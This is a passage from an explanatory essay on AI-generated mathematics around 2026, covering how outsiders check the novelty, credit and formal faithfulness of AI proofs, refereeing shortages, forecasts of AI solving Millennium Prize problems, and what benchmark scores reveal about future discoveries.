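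Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program ever stops, so no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This general limit doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking nine lines about the zeta function.

### Is it new?

A literature search can show that a result is already known, but it can't prove novelty. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing solutions in published papers. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. Two months later, Barreto's proof of #333 also turned out to be for a problem that had already been solved. Early in 2026, one of Axiom Math's proofs turned out to be what Scientific American called "a misrepresented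 literature search result".

People noticed the Erdős mistakes quickly because many of them follow Bloom's website. In a field that fewer people follow, a known result might pass as new for years. Even specialists who write a problem can miss earlier work on it. Scientific American reported that, after First Proof's first batch, the organisers learned that a proof nearly identical to the one for their ninth problem already existed. The ninth problem was one of only two that the public models they tried had solved correctly.

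AI search helps with part of this. Aletheia found forgotten solutions to nine Erdős problems, and an outsider can often confirm such a find by comparing two theorems. The comparison is much harder when the older paper uses different vocabulary. For instance, ProofCouncil used a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture without recognising it. An outsider who searched for "weighted coins" would probably have missed the connection too.

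A theorem can also be new while parts of its proof are someone else's work. *Two Mathematicians Recognised Their Own Work in the Proofs* (Vidmar, 2026) describes how this happened with OpenAI's ten results in August. Lean had certified every step, but it does not check where an argument came from. Scientific American reported that some experts called the release research misconduct.

### Five experts and one theorem

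On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's particles have mass.

OpenAI sent its material to a five-person committee chaired by David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP). KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the effort as a scientific collaboration to interpret the result. The committee withheld the proof while it worked, which caused considerable controversy.

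The committee accepted the result in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have detected this, because the theorem was true and its proof was valid. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

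This is a good division of labour. The experts had to know what a Yang–Mills theory is and turn that knowledge into tests a computer could run, but they did not have to follow every step of a proof hundreds of pages long. Evaluators could run the same tests on other groups' claimed constructions of the theory.

No such test exists for credit. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. An outsider could count a paper's citations but would not know which ones were missing.

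The work on a single theorem took a lot of time. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. By 25 November they had assessed the first submission, but they released the rest of OpenAI's material labelled "unassessed". They had also received several submissions from other groups and could not promise to review them all.

### Does it matter?

The physicist Matt Strassler complains in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026) that many news reports mistook the Yang–Mills result for a solution of the main mystery of the strong force. That mystery is why a theory that seems to describe massless particles turns out to have none. He thinks a solution would deserve a "WOW!". He agrees that the existence proof is important, but says it won't affect most experts' research, because experiments had already convinced them that the theory works.

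The fame of a problem is a risky guide to a result's importance for outsiders. Half of a Millennium Prize problem may matter much more to mathematicians than to physicists, and a result can carry a famous problem's name while settling only the less interesting part. The Navier–Stokes proof is a milder example of this, since it requires an external force.

Outsiders have usually relied on journals. Hiring, tenure and prize committees often use the prestige of a journal to judge a paper, and the quality of the papers to judge the mathematician. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, argues that some of these links are rapidly weakening. Publication in a journal that judges only the mathematics is still evidence that a theorem is good, but no longer that its author is a good mathematician. Someone measuring AI needs to know whether the theorem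 is good, so journal prestige may remain more useful for judging AI than for judging people, provided journals can find enough referees.

### Too few referees

Strassler writes that the world doesn't have enough experts to verify all the October papers and turn them into summaries that people can use. For its third batch, First Proof had about 30 referees and one week to grade at most 50 AI solutions. By that rough measure, 722 manuscripts would occupy about 430 referees for a week. The real figure would be higher because many of the October papers are much longer and most referees could judge only the papers in their own field.

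Ordinary mathematicians who use AI add to the refereeing load. An anonymous early-career researcher, also mentioned in Planet Musings, solved so many open problems with GPT Pro in one month that publishing all the solutions would mean writing ten papers in a semester. The researcher did not want to write that many, or "worse yet referee proportionately many".

Several tools reduce the work of comparing a paper with its Lean code. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which audits a paper item by item, assessing separately whether Lean has proved each item and whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. Vechev's group built HumanLean, which makes a formal proof easier to read by listing its assumptions and the outside results it uses. When the group formalised nine papers, human reviewers found no mismatches. But a sample of nine would contain no mismatches about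 one time in 20 even if more than a quarter of all papers had one.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper, so that the author can confirm the statement without reading the Lean proof. On one of its developers' own papers, about neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. But the method relies on an author who knows what the paper was supposed to mean. For a paper that only an AI system has written or read, a specialist would have to take the author's place.

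### AI referees and random audits

An AI referee that reads ordinary proofs would save much more time, but there is little evidence that it would be accurate. The AI judge for qtBench did well, but it was tested on artificial submissions. The evaluators for OpenProblemBench, who had the harder task of judging proofs, disagreed about how many problems the same model had solved, so at least some of them were wrong. De Moura doubts that adding another AI tool would solve the problem.

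AI referees are probably more useful for finding errors than for certifying that a proof has none, because a person can check a step that a model flags as false but has no particular step to check when the model reports no errors. Epoch AI used AI to find errors in this way when it corrected FrontierMath.

A better measurement is now possible because First Proof has published the third batch's AI solutions together with the experts' reports. Researchers could compare an AI referee's verdicts with the experts' verdicts. They would need a model trained before mid-October, since a later model's training data might include the reports.

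When there are too many papers to check, specialists could check a random sample. Suppose they checked 30 of the roughly 250 October theorems whose Lean code states the main result, and found all 30 statements faithful. They could then be fairly confident that at least nine in ten of the whole group were faithful. This would be enough for someone who wants to know how often AI succeeds, but not for a mathematician who wants to build on one particular theorem. A sensible audit would therefore always include the results that many others depend on.

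A random audit is also only as good as its auditors. The one at FrontierMath's launch greatly underestimated how many problems had errors.

### What mathematicians have asked for

In September, AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published recommendations for AI companies, informed by more than 600 survey replies. Its members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and the group says they are not paid for this work. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board and they decided to make it independent.

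AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) mainly argues that a company should do as much of the checking as it can before it hands a result to mathematicians. It should search the literature and cite earlier sources of an idea, even if its model found the idea independently. It should formalise proofs as far as possible and include the file that Comparator needs. It should also report the prompts, time and cost for every result, and how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. If nobody yet understands a proof, the company should help pay for the work of understanding it, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

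OpenAI drew on this advice in October, but it refused to stop testing unreleased models and departed from the advice in other ways. The group wanted results in a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the community. The group had also asked for the prompts for every result, but OpenAI shared them for only ten. OpenAI did promise to fund workshops on the major results.

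These recommendations would make a specialist's work easier, but they don't give specialists a reason to do it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concentrates on that problem. The summit's 32 participants want mathematicians to place less value on being first to prove a result, especially when AI can produce the argument with little effort. They want departments to give credit instead for turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, working on formal libraries, and posing new questions. They also say that authors should still take responsibility for what they publish, even when it has been checked formally or by AI.

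The anonymous researcher doubts that rewarding good explanations would work, because AI already explains proofs well and a department couldn't tell who had understood one. The researcher would abolish journals and have people earn credit by presenting results to each other at workshops. That would test understanding better, but it would reach far fewer papers. The Harvard participants admit their own changes may also increase the burden on faculty for a time.

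### Fields with a handful of experts, or none

A shortage of experts is a bigger problem when a theorem's statement is hard to understand than when its proof is long. Thousands of mathematicians can read the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean community could accept a 17-million-line proof of it within a day. Very few people can judge whether 5,600 lines of Lean correctly define the finite simple groups, even though Lean can check the accompanying proof just as well.

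In a field with only five experts, they may be the discoverer's rivals, or have work that the proof failed to cite. Their objections may still be right, but an outsider can't easily tell a fair objection from a biased one. Experts can reduce this problem by turning their objections into tests, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Others can then run the tests without trusting the experts' opinion of the result. The committee also thinks the group that reviews a proof should not set the rules for withholding it, and suggests that a professional society host the discussion of those rules.

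If an AI system invented a field, the field might have no experts. Outsiders could still look for consequences in mathematics they already know. If the new theory led to a proof of an old conjecture, and Mathlib already contained every definition in the conjecture, they could confirm that the theory was useful before anyone understood it. If the theory's theorems were all about its own definitions, Lean could still check the proofs, but someone would have to learn the subject to judge whether it was valuable.

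## What forecasters expected of AI in mathematics and what happened

Forecasters have to define in advance what will count as a discovery. They do this with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecasting question. A rule might require a journal to publish the proof, or a panel of experts to agree that the AI's contribution was important. Forecasts help measure progress because they record how hard a problem looked before anyone solved it, and it can easily look simpler afterward.

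Many forecasts about AI in mathematics concern the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's agents then settled the official Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Most forecasters had expected such results to come years or decades later.

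### Surveys, crowds and individuals

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem and proving publishable theorems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that solving a Millennium problem was feasible by September 2026, at least seven years earlier than the researchers forecast.

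These estimates are rough. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a response rate of 15%, and only about 250 people answered for each task. The phrasing of the questions also mattered a great deal. Half the respondents gave the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

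Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about a Millennium problem and requires the result to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median forecast moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, although models were improving quickly and an OpenAI model had by then disproved the unit distance conjecture. The June 2026 forecast gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Only 14 people had answered by the earlier date and 17 by the later one, so a few newcomers could have caused the change.

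The small group was not unusual, though. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* put the chance at 50%. Forecasters did better over short periods. In November 2024, 73 Metaculus users answering clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a median chance of 1% for a solution before July 2025, and none came.

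*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The median expert on the panel, known as LEAP, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The median forecast for this happening by 2030 was 20.4%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had a median of 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

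Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was much more optimistic. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* cites a January 2025 interview in which he expected a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem within 12 to 18 months. By contrast, according to a post on X cited in Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Tao suggested about a month before the proof that the Riemann hypothesis would take until 2050.

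| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | A Millennium problem reaches even odds after 2033 | Feasible by September 2026 |
| November 2024 | 73 Metaculus users | 1% chance that AI solves one before July 2025 | No solution by then |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis | DeepMind has a solution within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI had one after 20 months |
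| 2025 | LEAP experts | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Two solutions in 2026, no Clay prize yet |
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis solved in December 2059 | Proved in November 2026 |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | Independent AI solves a Millennium problem, with a journal paper, by December 2035 | Depends on the rules |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Riemann hypothesis solved in 2050 | Proved the next month |

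### How forecasts moved in 2026

The 2059 forecast in the table appears beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which stood at 38% at the time. Metaculus also has a separate, longer-running question on the Riemann hypothesis. Its forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and was 2035 just before the proof.

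OpenAI's ten results in August, the Navier–Stokes proof, and the October release with its theorem on the zeros of the zeta function all came between those two dates. The forecast moved in the right direction but was still about nine years too late when the proof appeared. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so people who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but he doesn't think they expected one in 2026.

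Claude did no better in an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted. It put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake had been to ignore the question itself as evidence, since people rarely ask about such a narrow window unless something has happened.

### One proof, several verdicts

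Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may still give different answers if their questions have different rules. The two Millennium solutions of 2026 show how much the answer depends on a question's wording.

| What the rules require | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory could do it within a year | Yes | Yes |
| AI "operating independently", with a paper in a peer-reviewed journal | Arguable, once a journal publishes it | Probably not |
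| No new mathematical insights from people | Arguable | Probably not |
| AI solved it or substantially assisted, and Clay accepts it | Probably, if Clay accepts it | Probably, if Clay accepts it |
| Clay awards the prize for a "positive proof" | No | Possible, but not before late 2028 |

It is hard to say whether the AI was "operating independently" on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and encouraged them to try various approaches. The staff later passed insights between groups, but those insights came from the agents' own intermediate results. One could therefore say that the staff managed the work and the agents did the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together. It adds that the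 solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Human mathematicians also build on published strategies, but a strict judge could still decide that the AI did not operate independently.

The rules in Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* are clearer. People may train and prompt the model, but the AI must produce the complete argument without new mathematical insights from people. The Navier–Stokes result is more likely to qualify under these rules, which explicitly allow prompting, but the Riemann proof is less likely to. Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might combine, and a judge would probably count that as an insight.

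"Substantially assist" is a much weaker requirement. In LEAP's version, five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field must agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely without the AI. Based on Alpöge's account of Claude's contribution, the Riemann proof would probably qualify. But LEAP also counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does.

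Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had accepted the Riemann proof on the day Alpöge announced it, Clay could not have considered it before November 2028. The institute also takes no direct submissions, so the Manifold rule allowing "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, read literally, describes something that cannot happen.

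In June 2026, Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Some traders seem to have overlooked the two-year waiting period. An award before 2028 would have required a journal to publish the solution before 2026, and no generally accepted solution existed. The market also requires a "positive proof" and excludes disproofs, so it would not count OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result even if Clay awarded a prize for it. Clay's statement of the problem allows either answer. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

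### What has been settled

The July 2025 deadline passed without a solution, so the 1% forecast was a good one. Events have also, in effect, settled a Manifold market from April 2026, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Traders had given OpenAI a 3% chance. A trader who thought the hypothesis was far beyond AI and another who expected Anthropic to prove it first would both have correctly bet against OpenAI.

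Questions that depend on journals or on Clay are still effectively open. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) responded to Alpöge's announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports the institute's position that a computer check alone does not satisfy the rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. Understanding is not one of the three conditions above, though general acceptance may well require it.

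A journal would have to publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028 for it to count toward LEAP's 2030 question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, notes that seven years passed between publication of the Poincaré proof and Clay's decision. A similar delay would push the Riemann prize into the 2030s.

A delay in Clay's acceptance of a solution could reward the wrong forecasters. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, and the panel's median was about 20%. If Clay accepts an AI-assisted solution in time, Mayland scores 0.36 and the median 0.64. If Clay accepts the same solution a year too late, Mayland scores 0.16 and the median 0.04.

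### Why most forecasts were late

The most explicit argument for a low forecast was based on how rarely people had solved the Millennium Problems. A commenter on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* added up the years each problem had been open, which came to 500, and counted one solution. That gives each problem a 1 in 500 chance of being solved per year. With six problems and seven years left before 2030, the chance of a solution is roughly 6 × 7/500, or 8.4%, which the commenter gave as 9%.

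This is a sensible starting point if the future resembles the past, but all 500 years came before AI could do research mathematics, so they don't show how much AI would raise the rate. If the old rate still applied and the problems were independent, the chance of two solutions in one year would be about 1 in 17,000.

Mayland also began with the base rate, estimating that the problems had been around for about 100 years on average, with one of the seven solved. He then raised his forecast well above what this implied, mainly because of Hassabis's statement. He had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and guessed that the other panellists had missed the statement or given it less weight. Forecasters had reasons to distrust such statements. Hassabis runs a company that benefits from optimism about AI, and an OpenAI executive's October 2025 announcement about ten Erdős problems turned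 out to describe solutions found in the existing literature. In March 2026, Manifold traders gave DeepMind's Navier–Stokes team a 13% chance of publishing a solution by 2027.

Other sceptics thought the goal was unrealistic. Häggström recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland said the same year that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. People who think that only a system far beyond human ability could prove the hypothesis will not expect a proof before such a system exists. LEAP's experts expected much slower general AI progress than the heads of leading AI companies did, which may partly explain why many of the experts thought a solution to a Millennium Prize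 Problem was far off.

Mayland saw that this reasoning was weak because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa (Moravec's paradox). He worried that how hard he found the problems would bias his forecast, although he also thought that solving them required deep thought over very long periods.

Forecasters who doubted that language models could invent new concepts would have expected a late date if they presumed, as Litt had, that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need such concepts. Since the proof appears to rely mostly on established tools, they may have overestimated what the problem required without underestimating AI's creativity.

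Häggström discusses a more general version of this idea, that a problem solved sooner than expected was perhaps easier than expected, and considers it mostly a way of avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people could reasonably have suspected AI of solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, until it solved the one they had most often named in advance. This is a strong reply to the suspicion that the Riemann hypothesis was singled out only after it was solved, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems are equally accessible. OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium problems in September and solved one.

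Forecasts of test scores were mostly closer, though some were also too low. In an AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and their median of 40% was close to the actual 40.7%. The same people underestimated scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual). Epoch AI suspects that some of them expected the Cybench tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. They still had a recent score to start from on every test, whereas people making forecasts about the Millennium problems had no series of partial solutions to extend.

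### Who came nearer

Hassabis's forecast was about two months early, and the solution came from a competitor, but he was still far closer than any of the crowd medians. He knew what his own teams were working on, and outsiders could not check this, so his success is not a reason to trust every company forecast.

Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median, and his reasoning holds up well. He argued that DeepMind was already using AI on these problems and that the AI was "not going to get worse". When he considered how he might turn out to be wrong, he concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

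Some traders also judged well what form the discovery would take. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* showed a 20% chance of a proof by people and AI together, 3% for AI alone and 1.7% for people alone. But only 16 people had traded, and small markets can be badly inconsistent. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* showed a 55% chance of a solution by the end of 2029, while the market on a solution before 2030 showed 31%.

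Häggström quotes a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about GPT-2, a model that could not reliably count past five. Alexander predicted that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to add large numbers, and then imagined giving the prompt "P != NP" to a program with almost unlimited resources. He was right that larger versions would do mathematics, but he gave no date, and nothing in his argument indicated whether this would take seven years or seventy.

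### P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no, but nobody had proved this by early December 2026. A year earlier, the Metaculus forecast for a solution was September 2072.

In the week of the Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, the implied chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money market. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. He also thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026 was too high, and that its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

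Two leading complexity theorists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post on 25 November that, for the first time, he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

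The disagreement is largely about what the recent results in neighbouring areas show. VP ≠ VNP concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications, while P versus NP covers every kind of computation, so a method that works for the first may fail for the second. Fortnow's point about the lack of an approach is therefore serious, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been a year ago, because number theorists also saw no way to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with existing concepts. We can learn little from the failure of OpenAI's agents in September, because the staff moved them to Navier–Stokes before they had spent long on the other problems.

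### Forecasts of new theories

*ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects AI to do more than solve problems that people have posed, such as P versus NP. In his medal lecture, he suggested that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He had just announced a temporary move to Google DeepMind, so he may be better informed than most mathematicians but also less impartial. At the same congress, Tao said that getting results into the accepted theory that students learn was the part of mathematics least open to optimisation by AI.

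Both could be right, because an AI system might introduce an excellent definition in 2028 that reaches textbooks only in the 2040s. A forecasting question would have to specify which of these events counts. The answer to "Will AI produce an insightful definition before 2030?" depends on who judges insight. "Will a graduate textbook credit a definition to an AI system before 2035?" is much easier to settle, but the answer could be no simply because textbooks take years to write, or because their authors credit the person who was using the system.

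## How far test scores can predict the next discoveries

Forecasters predicted the best FrontierMath score for 2025 to within a percentage point, but most of them expected the first Millennium Prize solution years later than it came. Scores on already solved problems did rise before the discoveries, but the discoveries did not follow at a regular enough interval for forecasters to date them, and the scores did not indicate which problem would be solved.

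### Which moved first

| Date | Tests with solved problems | Tests with open problems | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | FrontierMath: 2%, then 24% | | |
| 2025 | FrontierMath: 40.7% by December; Tier 4: 2% in July, later 19% | | Mostly forgotten solutions found in old papers |
| January–March 2026 | Tier 4: 38% | Epoch AI's open-problem set starts; first solution in March | Minor Erdős problems |
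| May | | | Unit distance conjecture |
| July–August | | OEIS Open: best score 44% | Jacobian conjecture; OpenAI's ten results |
| September | Corrected Tier 4: 100% | FrontierMath Erdős: 3% | Navier–Stokes |
| October | First Proof, third batch: 9 of 10 | 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures solved by anyone | Solutions or progress on 372 problems |
| November | | | Riemann hypothesis; VP ≠ VNP |

The solved-problem scores rose partly because of how Epoch AI measured them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* scores Grok 4 at 2% in July 2025, but network errors spoiled eight of its 48 attempts. In November 2025, Epoch AI began to allow models ten times as many tokens per problem, and in June 2026 it corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Effects like these could not explain the whole rise from 2% to 100%.

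Anyone who inferred from the scores of early 2026 that research results were coming would have been right. But a Tier 4 score of 38% in March gave no reason to expect that a conjecture from 1946 would be resolved in May. FrontierMath Erdős couldn't have helped predict the first famous results because Epoch AI published it after them, on 1 September.

On the fairly easy problems in OEIS Open, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored on average only a few percentage points higher than older models, and Adamczewski concluded that they were not "a qualitative jump". Yet Claude Fable had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and solved five of OpenAI's ten August problems. The average score did not reflect the enormous improvement in the best single result.

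Forecasts of the test scores themselves also got worse. Around May, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of at least 80% by the end of the year at 16%. On 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in Epoch AI's own run, so Tier 4 could not measure any further improvement in the seven weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

The scores were a poor guide to who would find that proof. In September, GPT-6 Astra set the record on an Epoch AI index that combines many mathematics benchmarks. In May, Epoch AI had found that Claude models did worse in mathematics than their general ability suggested, although the gap seemed to be narrowing. A forecaster with only these figures would have expected the proof to come from OpenAI. This is only one event, so it doesn't show that scores are a poor guide in general.

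### What 2 out of 68 can show

A score from a small test is compatible with many underlying success rates. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails on all 68 conjectures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁸. This chance is 5% when *p* = 4.3%, so by the usual one-in-20 standard, a score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with any true rate up to about 4%.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 out of 68, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true rate of 0.4% would solve two or more about 3% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10% would solve two or fewer about as often.

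These ranges overlap, so a single run is weak evidence that Astra is better than the models that scored zero. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them and luck decided which model solved each, a given model would solve both about a quarter of the time. The repeat attempts are better evidence. Astra solved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four, while four other models each failed at both.

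The repeat attempts also show that Astra's chance of solving a conjecture varies across the list, so the 3% figure does not apply to each one. Its chance is high on those two, moderate on three others, and probably close to zero on most of the rest. The range of 0.4% to 10% would apply to a larger pool of problems only if the 68 were a random sample from it, but Bloom chose them by hand.

### Where the $10,000 comes from

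If an attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, at a cost of *c*/*p*. With *c* = $300 and *p* = 3%, that is $10,000, the figure Adamczewski and Bloom give. Because *p* is uncertain, the expected cost could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $75,000.

That is the cost at the planned limit. Because of the pricing mix-up, the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. This would put the actual cost of Astra's run at about $37,000, or nearly $19,000 for each of the two counted solutions.

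The $10,000 figure can't be used as the price of a particular theorem, because the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A mathematician who spends $10,000 on 33 attempts at the Erdős–Straus conjecture may have no chance of success at all. On a list of problems where the success rate is ten times lower, the expected cost is $100,000, and where the rate is zero, the expected cost is undefined.

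The cost per solution also depends on whether it includes failures. On OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8's solutions cost about $10 each, but its 345 failures cost up to $50 each, which brings the total to as much as $127 per solution. The $127 figure is the one to compare with $10,000, and the eightyfold difference comes mostly from the choice of problems.

### Why success rates don't extrapolate

A success rate depends on both the model and the list of problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored very differently on OEIS Open and Bloom's list. Predicting the rate on a new list would require knowing how hard its problems are, which nobody knows until someone solves them.

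Removing solved problems from a fixed list makes the list harder over time. Suppose a list has ten easy problems, which a model solves 90% of the time, and 90 hard ones, which it solves 1% of the time. The model will solve about ten of the 100. If the organisers remove those and run the same model again, it will solve about two of the remaining 90, and its score will fall from 10% to 2%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first score would have expected it to solve nine of the 90.

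Solutions also come in clusters. A proof of any one of the three Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures on Bloom's list would disprove the other two, so one theorem would be worth 3 points out of 68, more than Astra's whole score. If one insight settled all seven conjectures about Sidon sets, which Bloom would find very surprising, the score would rise by ten percentage points. Outside benchmarks, Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days of the unit distance result, and Leech and colleagues count four other papers in the October release that cite its theorem on the zeta function. The ranges calculated above assume that problems are solved independently, so the real uncertainty is greater.

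Outsiders mostly test released models, while laboratories have stronger ones. The September test was unusual because OpenAI provided a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release, but the company soon had a model that was better at mathematics. Epoch AI published the 3% score on 1 September. On 5 September, agents running an unreleased model finished the Navier–Stokes proof, and on 6 October OpenAI released solutions to many of the 17 conjectures on Bloom's list that are now solved. A score of 10%, the top of the range for Astra, would have meant seven. The comparison isn't exact, since people solved some of the 17 and the October model wasn't held to a $300 limit or required to produce a Lean proof. But anyone who used the September score to predict October's results was extrapolating from a different model than the one that produced them.

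Released models can also do more than anyone has asked of them. Alpöge repeated half of OpenAI's August results with Claude Fable once it was clear which problems were worth trying.

### Spending, cost and length of task

Adamczewski uses his OEIS Open results to predict that the best current models would resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures with a budget of $200 per conjecture, which anyone with the money can check. But the gain of about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in budget can't continue forever. At that rate, going from 44% at $200 to 100% would take about $80 million per conjecture. On Bloom's harder list, larger budgets and repeated attempts added only three solutions. Spending seems to predict how many more problems of a familiar kind a model will solve, but it is little use for predicting progress on problems beyond the model's reach.

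Falling costs have the same limitation. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at First Proof's second batch cost about $23 per solved problem, and GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the third cost about $5. The batches contained different problems, so the comparison is rough. A better model can even cost more per solution, because the extra problems it solves are the expensive ones. On OEIS Open, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the conjectures at an average of $6 per success, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% at $10.

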